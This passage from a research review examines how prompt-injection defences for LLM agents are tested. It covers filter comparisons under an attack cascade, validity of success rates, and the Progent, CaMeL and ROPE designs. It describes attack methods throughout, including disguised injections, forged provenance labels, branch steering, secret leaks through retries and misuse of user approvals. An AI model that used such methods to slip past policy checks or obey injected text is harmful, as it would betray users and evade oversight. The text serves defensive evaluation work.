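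Both filters look good after stage 1. After stage 2, PromptArmor has failed in most cases and the Sanitizer looks strong. Stage 3 more than doubles the attack success rate against the Sanitizer but hardly changes the rate against PromptArmor. An evaluator who stopped after stage 2 would have missed over half of the successful attacks on the Sanitizer and overstated the gap between the filters by 14 points. The Sanitizer still had the lower attack success rate after stage 3. The agent's utility was 57.5% with either filter, so the Sanitizer's lower rate didn't come from the agent completing fewer tasks.

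The amount each stage adds is a poor guide to its strength. Stage 3 had only 28% of the cases left to attack under PromptArmor, compared with 87.5% under the Sanitizer. It broke about one in eight of those remaining cases under PromptArmor and one in five under the Sanitizer. Even these shares aren't comparable, because PromptArmor's remaining cases had survived templates that broke most of the others. If stage 3 had run first, it would probably have produced many of the successes counted under stage 2.

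The cascade also mixes the two kinds of comparison. Stage 2 gives both filters the same text, while Stage 3 gives them the same attacker and the same number of rounds. The Stage 2 figures of 64.0 and 12.5 points therefore partly reflect how well seven particular templates suit each filter. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the difference to the Sanitizer rewriting the output, which is plausible, but they did not test that explanation separately.

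The attacker in stage 3 was fairly weak. It had only a one-line description of each defence, although the Sanitizer's full prompt is public, and it was limited to ten rounds, whereas Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 queries. Bhagwatkar and colleagues write that bypassing the Sanitizer takes a much more capable attacker than earlier tests used. The 30.0% result supports this when compared with their own earlier stages, but it doesn't show what a better search would achieve. They also say that the cascade bypasses all existing defences, but a test of two filters can't establish that.

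### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the underlying quantities would support the conclusion if we knew them exactly. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. More patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be wrong. The second, measurement validity, requires each measured rate to be a good estimate of the quantity it stands for.

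They ask evaluators to define that quantity through a threat model with three parts: a criterion for success, a distribution of attacker goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Testing each defence with the same attack text or with the same attacker effort can meet the first condition, but the two methods support different conclusions. Using the same text can show which defence stops a known attack more often, but not which would better resist an attacker who adapts, however many trials the evaluator runs.

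The number of attempts is a condition that's easy to overlook. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that counted the best of about 50 attempts for each of 17 jailbreaking methods but tried plain, unaltered requests only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time and the best jailbreak 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times each, at a setting that makes the model's answers more random, 83% succeeded at least once. The two papers used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but repetition alone could explain most of the jailbreak's apparent gain.

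The same control would help with prompt injection. The cascade makes 18 attempts per case if it uses all seven templates and all ten rounds, so part of its gain over stage 1 could come from the extra attempts. An evaluator could check this by running the stage 1 template 18 times on each case.

Validity also depends on whether the attacker's tasks are really attacks. In the jailbreaking study, ten requests were supposed to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one clearly did, seven were borderline and two did not. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found a similar problem in InjecAgent. In one case, the user asks the agent to read an email about a project, and the injected text is a request to give an emergency vehicle priority at certain intersections. Without more information about the user's job, a filter has little basis for classifying this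 as an attack. If many cases are like this, a defence can lower its attack success rate by deleting ordinary content.

If a language model judges whether attacks succeed, the evaluator should measure its errors separately for each defence and attack. Chouldechova and colleagues also note that mistakes in aggregation or scoring often cannot be corrected afterwards unless the researchers kept detailed records of every attempt.

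### A combined procedure

These proposals overlap. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), a paper by the security company LaunchSafe that has not been peer reviewed, adds another. No single paper sets out the whole procedure below. Parts marked "inference" follow from the evidence but go beyond what these papers recommend.

1. Fix the threat model before running any attack, including what the attacker sees and what counts as success. Small differences matter. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, the same attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash 27% of the time when the target's reasoning was hidden and 39% when it was visible. LaunchSafe's protocol also states in advance what a low or a high rate would mean, which makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

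2. Run every attack on the undefended baseline. If an attack rarely works there, its failure against a defence shows little. Jia and colleagues include this baseline in their results, and the hand-written attack shows why it is worth repeating after each adaptation. Making it a condition for using an attack is an inference.

3. Adapt the attack to each defence, with the same maximum budget for all of them. Jia and colleagues supply the demand for adaptation, and the cascade supplies an equal number of rounds. Different mechanisms need different attacks. For system-level defences, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* suggests trying to forge the labels that mark where data came from, to persuade a user who has to approve an action, and to find ways around a fixed policy. The evaluator should also repeat the static attack as many times as the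 adaptive attacker gets to try, which is an inference from Chouldechova and colleagues' experiment.

4. Keep the static attacks, and count a case as broken if any attack breaks it. The cascade does this by design. Adaptation can make an attack worse, as it did for the hand-written attack on SecAlign.

5. Try every injection that worked against one defence on all the others. This step is an inference. In the example of defences A and B, both would face both texts, and the totals would be between 60% and 76% for A and between 64% and 76% for B, depending on how far the broken cases overlap. There is indirect evidence that sharing helps. In the Google DeepMind experiments behind the swarm paper, Gemini 4 Argon started with no stored strategies and attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash. It succeeded 65% of the time when it kept no record of what worked, and 95% when it could reuse strategies from earlier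 scenarios. That sharing was between scenarios and not between defences, so the gain from exchanging attacks might be smaller.

6. Add human testers, as Nasr and colleagues recommend. Give each defence the same number of hours and assign testers to defences at random. The random assignment is an inference from their competition, where differences between the attackers probably distorted the rates.

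7. Rerun the winning injections on fresh trials and use those results for the comparison. CAISI scored its best attack on held-out tasks, but extending this to every defence in a comparison is an inference. Fresh trials sometimes have to be new cases. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* uses settings under which the models always give the same output, so rerunning an injection on the same case would only repeat the first result.

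8. Report utility, the budget and confidence intervals along with the attack success rate. LaunchSafe's protocol adds how often the defence asks the user for approval and how much it slows the agent down, since users who see too many requests may approve them without reading. Intervals matter because adaptive tests are small. With 40 cases, 4 successes give a 95% interval of about 4% to 23%, and 8 successes give about 10% to 35%, so a defence with half the measured rate of another might not be better. If both defences faced the same cases, comparing them case by case is more precise than comparing two separate intervals (another inference).

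### Costs and ways to game the test

Adaptive tests require a lot of computation. One full comparison in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* could take 224,000 queries (seven targets, 100 scenarios and up to 320 queries per scenario), though searches stop when they succeed. To reduce the computation, the researchers ran only the model turn after the injection instead of the whole task. This is suitable for testing whether a model makes a particular tool call, but it would miss an attack that needs several steps or a defence that acts later.

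Other researchers save money by using fewer cases. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* runs six adaptive attacks on 40 cases, ten from each AgentDojo environment. Cutting the search budget to run more cases gives a narrower confidence interval but may leave the result further from the worst case. The cascade is a sensible compromise because it runs no further attacks on cases where a simple template has already succeeded.

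The Google DeepMind researchers report that they could not reproduce most earlier adaptive attackers, because the developers had withheld their code or their trained attacker models for fear of misuse. The one open implementation they found, from Meta's Prompt Siren project, broke 2 of 80 AgentDojo cases on Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's added safeguards. The researchers' own attacker broke 6, using 25 queries per case. A difference of four cases could easily be chance, so this comparison doesn't settle which attacker is stronger.

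Attack success rates can also vary under what seem to be the same conditions. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports a success rate of 89% in one table and 83% in another for Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking Gemini 3.6 Flash. An evaluator should repeat the whole search several times before treating a gap of that size as a difference between defences.

If everyone adopts the same adaptive attacker, developers can train against it, and it becomes another familiar attack. Choosing the version of a defence that scores best on a standard test has the same effect, even if developers don't intend it. One remedy is to keep at least one method out of development and use it only in the final comparison, as He et al. did when they tested retrained agents with attacks not used in training. The standard attacker also has to improve over time. If the field had settled on Gemini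 3.8 Flash as its attacker, Gemini 4 Argon would have a perfect score.

Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal skill. An attacker has to work out what each defence assumes and how to violate it, and may understand one defence much better than another. Developers know their own defence best, but they have a reason to stop looking for attacks once the success rate is low enough to publish. They have no such reason to stop when attacking rival defences. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built both the cascade and the filter that did best against it, and although their stage 3 broke 30% of the Sanitizer's cases, outsiders can't tell how hard they tried to do better.

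Automated attackers make the effort easier to check, because anyone can inspect their instructions and budget, and a capable model depends less on the evaluator's own ideas. But their skill also varies, and may vary by defence. The Google DeepMind researchers suggest that skill at prompt injection rises with general hacking ability. Among five attacker models, those that scored higher on a benchmark of exploiting software flaws mostly did better at prompt injection, though one pair was out of order against Gemini 3.6 Flash. Five models are too few to establish the link. If it holds, a published hacking score could help readers judge how strong an unfamiliar attacker was, but not whether that attacker suited one defence better than another. An outside team could make the attacks more even across defences by asking the developers of each defence to suggest attacks on all the others, then running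 every suggestion under the same budget.

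## When a strong attack fails: telling a sound defence from a poor attack

A failed adaptive attack can mean that the defence is sound or that the attacker searched badly, and the low success rate alone doesn't show which. A test of Progent, a system-level defence, shows how hard it can be to tell.

### An attack on Progent that did worse than the template

Progent checks each tool call's name and arguments against rules and blocks any call the rules don't allow. Ordinary program code does the checking, so an injection can't change how the rules are applied. But a language model writes the rules from the user's request and can revise them after reading tool outputs, so an injection in those outputs might change the rules themselves.

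*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) reports an attack on that weak point. Researchers at LaunchSafe wrote an injection that presents the attacker's task as a harmless, already authorised step, hoping the model would add the necessary tool to the rules. Progent's developers had tried this kind of attack with GPT-4o and reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. The LaunchSafe researchers used a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write the rules. They paired the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments with every attacker task, and ran the whole test three times.

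| Environment | No defence, standard template | Progent, standard template | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent stopped most of the template's attacks. The adaptive attack did worse than the template on average, and on Slack the attack success rate fell from 10.8% to 4.2%. The researchers suggest that the disguise made the text less forceful, so the agent followed it less often, and that this outweighed any gain from changing the rules. They warn that their low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

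The differences also rest on few cases. On Slack, the rates work out to 13 successes in 120 runs with the template and 5 with the adaptive attack. In banking, they work out to 4 and 8 in 216 runs. The three repetitions used the same cases at the agent's least random setting, so they show that the result is repeatable but add little evidence about other cases. The paper dismisses the 1.8-point rise in banking as within one standard deviation, but both standard deviations reported for it are smaller (0.7 and 1.3).

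The workspace results are not evidence for or against Progent, because the template never succeeded there even without a defence. In one logged run, the agent read an injection in a calendar entry, ignored it and answered the user's question.

Progent also made the agent less useful. With the template in place, the share of user tasks completed fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls.

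The paper specifies a stronger test than the one LaunchSafe ran. The attacker should know the policy, optimise its text against the running defence, forge labels of origin, deceive users who approve actions, and look for side channels, which are indirect signals such as timing or error messages. The test would cover Progent, CaMeL and any similar defence with available code, on all 629 AgentDojo cases and a second benchmark. If the success rate stayed near zero under a strong, optimised attack, LaunchSafe's researchers would count that as evidence that defences outside the model are meaningfully stronger than filters and trained models. Their own attack used a single hand-written template and no search. They propose trying a gradient search next, as well as an attack that uses only tools the policy already allows, so it doesn't need to change the rules.

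Other attacks have since done better against Progent. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (*ROPE*, 2026) ran the AutoDojo search against it on AgentDyn's tasks. The search succeeded more than 12% of the time on both GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, a large open model. On AgentDojo, an attack that spreads its goal over several innocent-looking steps succeeded 8.7% and 15.1% of the time on the same two models. These results come from the developers of a rival defence, and the agents and tasks differ from LaunchSafe's. The results still show that 2.6% is a poor guide to how vulnerable Progent can be.

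### Checking the attack

An evaluator can test the attack as well as the defence. An adaptive attack that can fall back on static attacks should succeed at least as often as the best of them. If its measured success rate is lower, either the search produced weaker attacks or the evaluator didn't allow the fallback. AutoDojo occasionally scores below the static rate for the second reason, because Ma and colleagues barred it from returning its starting texts unchanged. LaunchSafe's figures also fail this check. Keeping the better attack in each environment gives a mean of 4.8%, which is a tighter lower bound than 2.6%.

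The attack success rate also should not fall as the search budget or the attacker's access grows. An attacker with 200 queries can stop after 100, and one who has the model's weights can ignore them. If the rate falls by more than chance would explain, the search is using the extra queries or access poorly. AutoDojo's optimiser, for instance, did worse against a filter when it could see the filter's verdicts. If the rate is still rising when the budget runs out, the evaluator has stopped too early to learn much about a more persistent attacker.

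The attack should succeed on the undefended agent. LaunchSafe never ran its adaptive attack without Progent, which is the most serious gap in the study. If the disguised text had hijacked the undefended agent in 58% of the Slack cases, as the template did, a rate of 4.2% with Progent would mean the defence stopped nearly all of those hijackings. But if the rate without Progent had been only 5%, there would have been very few hijackings for it to stop.

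Success on the undefended agent shows that the text can steer the model, but it doesn't show that the attacker can get past this type of defence. To test that, the evaluator can weaken the defence on purpose, for example by writing Progent rules that allow the tool the attacker needs. If the attack still fails, the cause is that the agent isn't following the text, not the rules. If the attack succeeds with those rules and fails with the normal ones, the normal rules are stopping it. Logs can also help, because they show whether the agent attempted the attacker's tool call before the defence blocked it.

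Ma and colleagues tested ROPE, a defence that checks where the values in a tool call came from. On GPT-4o-mini in AgentDyn, the standard attack template succeeded 49.6% of the time with no defence and 0.3% with ROPE. When the researchers loosened ROPE's rules to accept any value from the environment, the rate rose to 30.6%. So the agent was still following many of the injections, and the normal rules were blocking the resulting tool calls.

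These checks can expose a weak attack, but passing them all doesn't prove that an attack is strong, because it could still miss a technique that nobody has thought of.

### Upper bounds from the design

The other way to gain confidence in a defence is to show that the system's design makes some attacks impossible. This puts an upper bound on the worst-case attack success rate, which can't exceed the share of cases that the guarantee leaves uncovered. If the guarantee rules out every attack in 70 of 100 cases, the worst-case rate is at most 30%, however good attacks become, because they can succeed only in the other 30 cases.

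*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) studies agents that follow a plan fixed before they read any untrusted text. If, when it first reads untrusted text, such an agent permanently loses every tool that an injection could call, it leaks nothing that the same plan wouldn't have leaked with a model that ignores injections. The proof, which has been checked by computer, holds for any wording of the injection and for a model that obeys every injection. But it assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the model's decision about when to obey doesn't depend on the user's secrets. It covers only information leaks, not other harmful actions such as deleting a file.

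The same analysis gives no such guarantee for spotlighting. Dongol lets the attacker choose how the model responds to text, so however the operator marks untrusted content, some possible model would still follow the instructions in it. Spotlighting is secure only if the real model doesn't follow instructions in marked content, which is what an attack success rate is meant to measure.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from untrusted data

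CaMeL lets an agent keep using its tools after encountering untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describe its main parts. Suppose again that a user asks for the names and email addresses of the people invited to a networking event, and that an attacker has planted an instruction in the calendar entry to send an email.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and none of the untrusted data. It writes a short program that searches the calendar, extracts the guests' details and shows them to the user.
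2. An interpreter runs the program. The calendar tool returns the entry, including the planted order, and the program stores it as data that the planning model never reads.
3. A second model, called the quarantined model, reads the entry and extracts the names and addresses. It has no tools, and it can only return values in the format the program asked for.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may see it, and it carries the labels along when the program combines values.
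5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels on the arguments with that tool's security policy. If the policy doesn't allow the call, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

The first three steps are enough to stop this attack because the program contains no call to the email tool, so the planted instruction can't trigger an email however the attacker words it. If the user had asked the agent to email the guests, the program would contain such a call, and an injection might get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as a guest's address. CaMeL would then depend on the labels and policies in the last two steps.

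In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) estimated how often each part matters by sorting AgentDojo's 144 banking cases by whether a program written for the user's task could plausibly contain the calls the attacker needs. In 97 cases, such a program would not plausibly contain those calls, so separating the plan from the data should stop the attack by itself. If that separation never failed, the worst-case attack success rate would be at most 47 out of 144, or 33%, even without policies.

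When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL with its policy checks off, the separation failed against only two attacks in the group of 97. Both were on a task where the agent must read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model had written a program with a branch for each tool, and the file's contents determined which branches ran, even though the planning model never read the file. With the policy checks on, CaMeL stopped every attack in the runs that finished.

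The policies reduce utility considerably. On clean data, turning the checks on reduced the share of banking tasks CaMeL completed from 66.7% to 37.5% with one model and from 70.8% to 37.5% with another. CaMeL's developers reported a much smaller loss, according to LaunchSafe's paper: 77% of AgentDojo tasks completed under attack, compared with 84% without the defence, using almost three times as many tokens. The loss probably depends on the tasks and on how strict the policies are.

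### Later attacks on the CaMeL design

The planner's program can contain conditions that depend on untrusted content. An attacker who controls that content can choose which of the actions written by the planner the agent takes, which *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls branch steering. For example, if the program buys an item when a web page shows that it is in stock, the owner of the page can trigger the purchase by listing the item as in stock, whether or not it is.

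A condition can also leak information. In one of Dongol's models, an agent with CaMeL-style labels sends the attacker a 1 or a 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer to a question. Both numbers are harmless constants, so they pass the label check. But if an injection makes the answer depend on the user's private notes, the number reveals something about them. CaMeL has a strict mode that is meant to prevent this leak by labelling values according to the conditions that determined them, but Dongol did not model it.

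Garby and colleagues found two more gaps by studying CaMeL's code. The interpreter updates labels only on the branch a program takes, so a variable left unchanged can reveal a secret without carrying its label. The loop that retries failed programs also runs outside the interpreter. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal that secret one bit at a time. Both leaks require the planner to write a program with the right structure, so they are gaps in the tracking rather than ready-made injections. CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is complete.

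Garby and colleagues built a system that does have such a proof, but the attacker still succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. The agent's program had explicitly declared a file's contents trustworthy before using them to make a payment, and the proof assumes that such declarations are correct.

### How ROPE blocks a value by its origin

A ROPE agent reads untrusted content directly and can change its plan as it goes. The defence controls which values may reach the sensitive parts of a tool call.

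1. Before deployment, the developers list every tool that changes something or sends data out. They mark the sensitive parameters, such as a payee, and give each a default rule about where its value may come from.
2. For each task, a language model called the router reads the user's request and trusted account details, but no tool outputs. It identifies any sources the user named and adjusts the rules to fit the request.
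3. While the agent works, ordinary program code labels each piece of content by its origin, using the platform's own records, such as the verified sender of an email. It ignores what the text claims about itself.
4. Before any call on the list, program code checks each sensitive value against its rule. For most such parameters, the value must appear in full in a source the rule accepts, or the call doesn't go through.

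Suppose the user asks the agent to pay Alice at the account number in her email. An attacker has put a different number on a web page the agent also reads. The attacker might present it as an order, an invoice or a polite correction from Alice, and the agent might accept it. The attacker's number still appears only on the web page, so ROPE blocks the payment. Ma and colleagues prove that this holds in general. ROPE's decision about a value depends only on the value, the rules and the trusted sources, so rewording untrusted text can change what the agent tries to do but not which values ROPE allows.

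The guarantee assumes that the platform's labels are truthful, that attackers can't get their own values into the user's trusted records, and that the list of tools and parameters is complete. If the developers forget a parameter, the guarantee doesn't cover it. The rules also have to be right for the task. When Claude Opus 4.8 was the router, it loosened two default rules, and the standard attack template succeeded 0.3% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. Gemini 3 Flash loosened 67, and the template succeeded 5.8% of the time. Forbidding the router to loosen any default brought the rate to zero for every router tested, but with the cheaper routers the agent then completed at most 18.3% of its tasks.

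With ROPE as the defence and Opus as the router, GPT-4o-mini completed 36.7% of AgentDyn's tasks on clean data. It completed 46.7% without a defence, 18.3% with DRIFT and 6.7% with Progent. AutoDojo's search hardly raised the attack success rate against ROPE, and the attack that spreads its goal over several steps never succeeded. However, ROPE's developers ran these tests themselves, and the attackers' goals came from existing benchmarks. An attacker who can choose a goal could aim for something ROPE doesn't check.

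The successful attacks show what those goals might be. Across both benchmarks and four models, the standard template succeeded in 51 cases. In 23, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its reply to the user, which involves no tool call. In 21, it passed on the attacker's content, such as a phishing link, to a recipient the user had chosen. ROPE checks the recipient, but it can't check free text in the same way. In the other 7, the user had left a sensitive value entirely to untrusted content. None of these cases contradicts the proof, because none put a value from untrusted text into a parameter that an origin rule protected.

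The same rules can block legitimate tasks. In one test with no attacker, the user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. Anyone could have written the bill, so ROPE rejected the correct account number as it would have rejected an attacker's. Rejecting correct information because of its source was the main reason for 83 of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE had blocked a call.

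### What approvals and trusted requests assume

Some designs ask the user to approve an action that the policy would otherwise block. Dongol shows that the protection depends on what the user approves. If the user approves one use of the messaging tool, an injection can use that approval first to send private data, and the monitor then blocks the user's own message. If the user approves the exact message, only that message can go out. Even then, an attacker who can see when each step happens might learn whether a piece of private data matches the approved text.

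These results assume that users read what they approve. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security vendor, recommend asking for approval only for the riskier actions, so that people keep reading the approval prompts. They also point out that CaMeL trusts the user's request completely. ROPE does too. A user who pastes an attacker's text into the request puts it in the only input that both designs trust.

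A security proof also needs a separate measurement of utility, because a defence can be secure without being useful. Dongol notes that a monitor that denies every tool call counts as secure. In the same paper, one agent with CaMeL-style labels is secure only because it refuses to send even the reply the user wanted.

### How much each kind of evidence should change a reader's mind

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a defence is sound, meaning that no attack the threat model allows will work. A strong attack would get past an unsound defence 90% of the time, and a weak one 10% of the time. If the strong attack fails, the chance that the defence is sound rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 91%. If the weak attack fails, it rises only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 53%.

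Nobody knows these percentages for a real attack. The checks described above help a reader estimate them, as does the attack's record against similar defences later found to be unsound. LaunchSafe's adaptive attack did worse than the template, and nobody ran it on the undefended agent, so its failure is little evidence that Progent is sound. The fall in the template's success rate from 25.8% to 4.2% is better evidence, but it shows only that Progent stops a familiar attack on a weak agent.

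When a strong attack fails, other attackers with similar access, budgets and goals will probably find the defence difficult to break too. A better-funded attacker or a new technique could still succeed. A proof also covers attackers with unlimited budgets and techniques that nobody has invented, but only for the actions it describes and while its assumptions hold. If ROPE's assumptions hold, an account number found only in an attacker's text will never reach a payee field that an origin rule protects, but the agent may still give dishonest advice about hotels.

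Evaluators should therefore still attack a design that has a proof, but target the proof's assumptions. They can try to write to a record that the platform labels as the user's own, look for a tool missing from the developers' list, or check whether the deployed code does what the proof describes. Garby and colleagues found the gaps in CaMeL's tracking by reading its code, and more injections from AgentDojo might never have revealed them.
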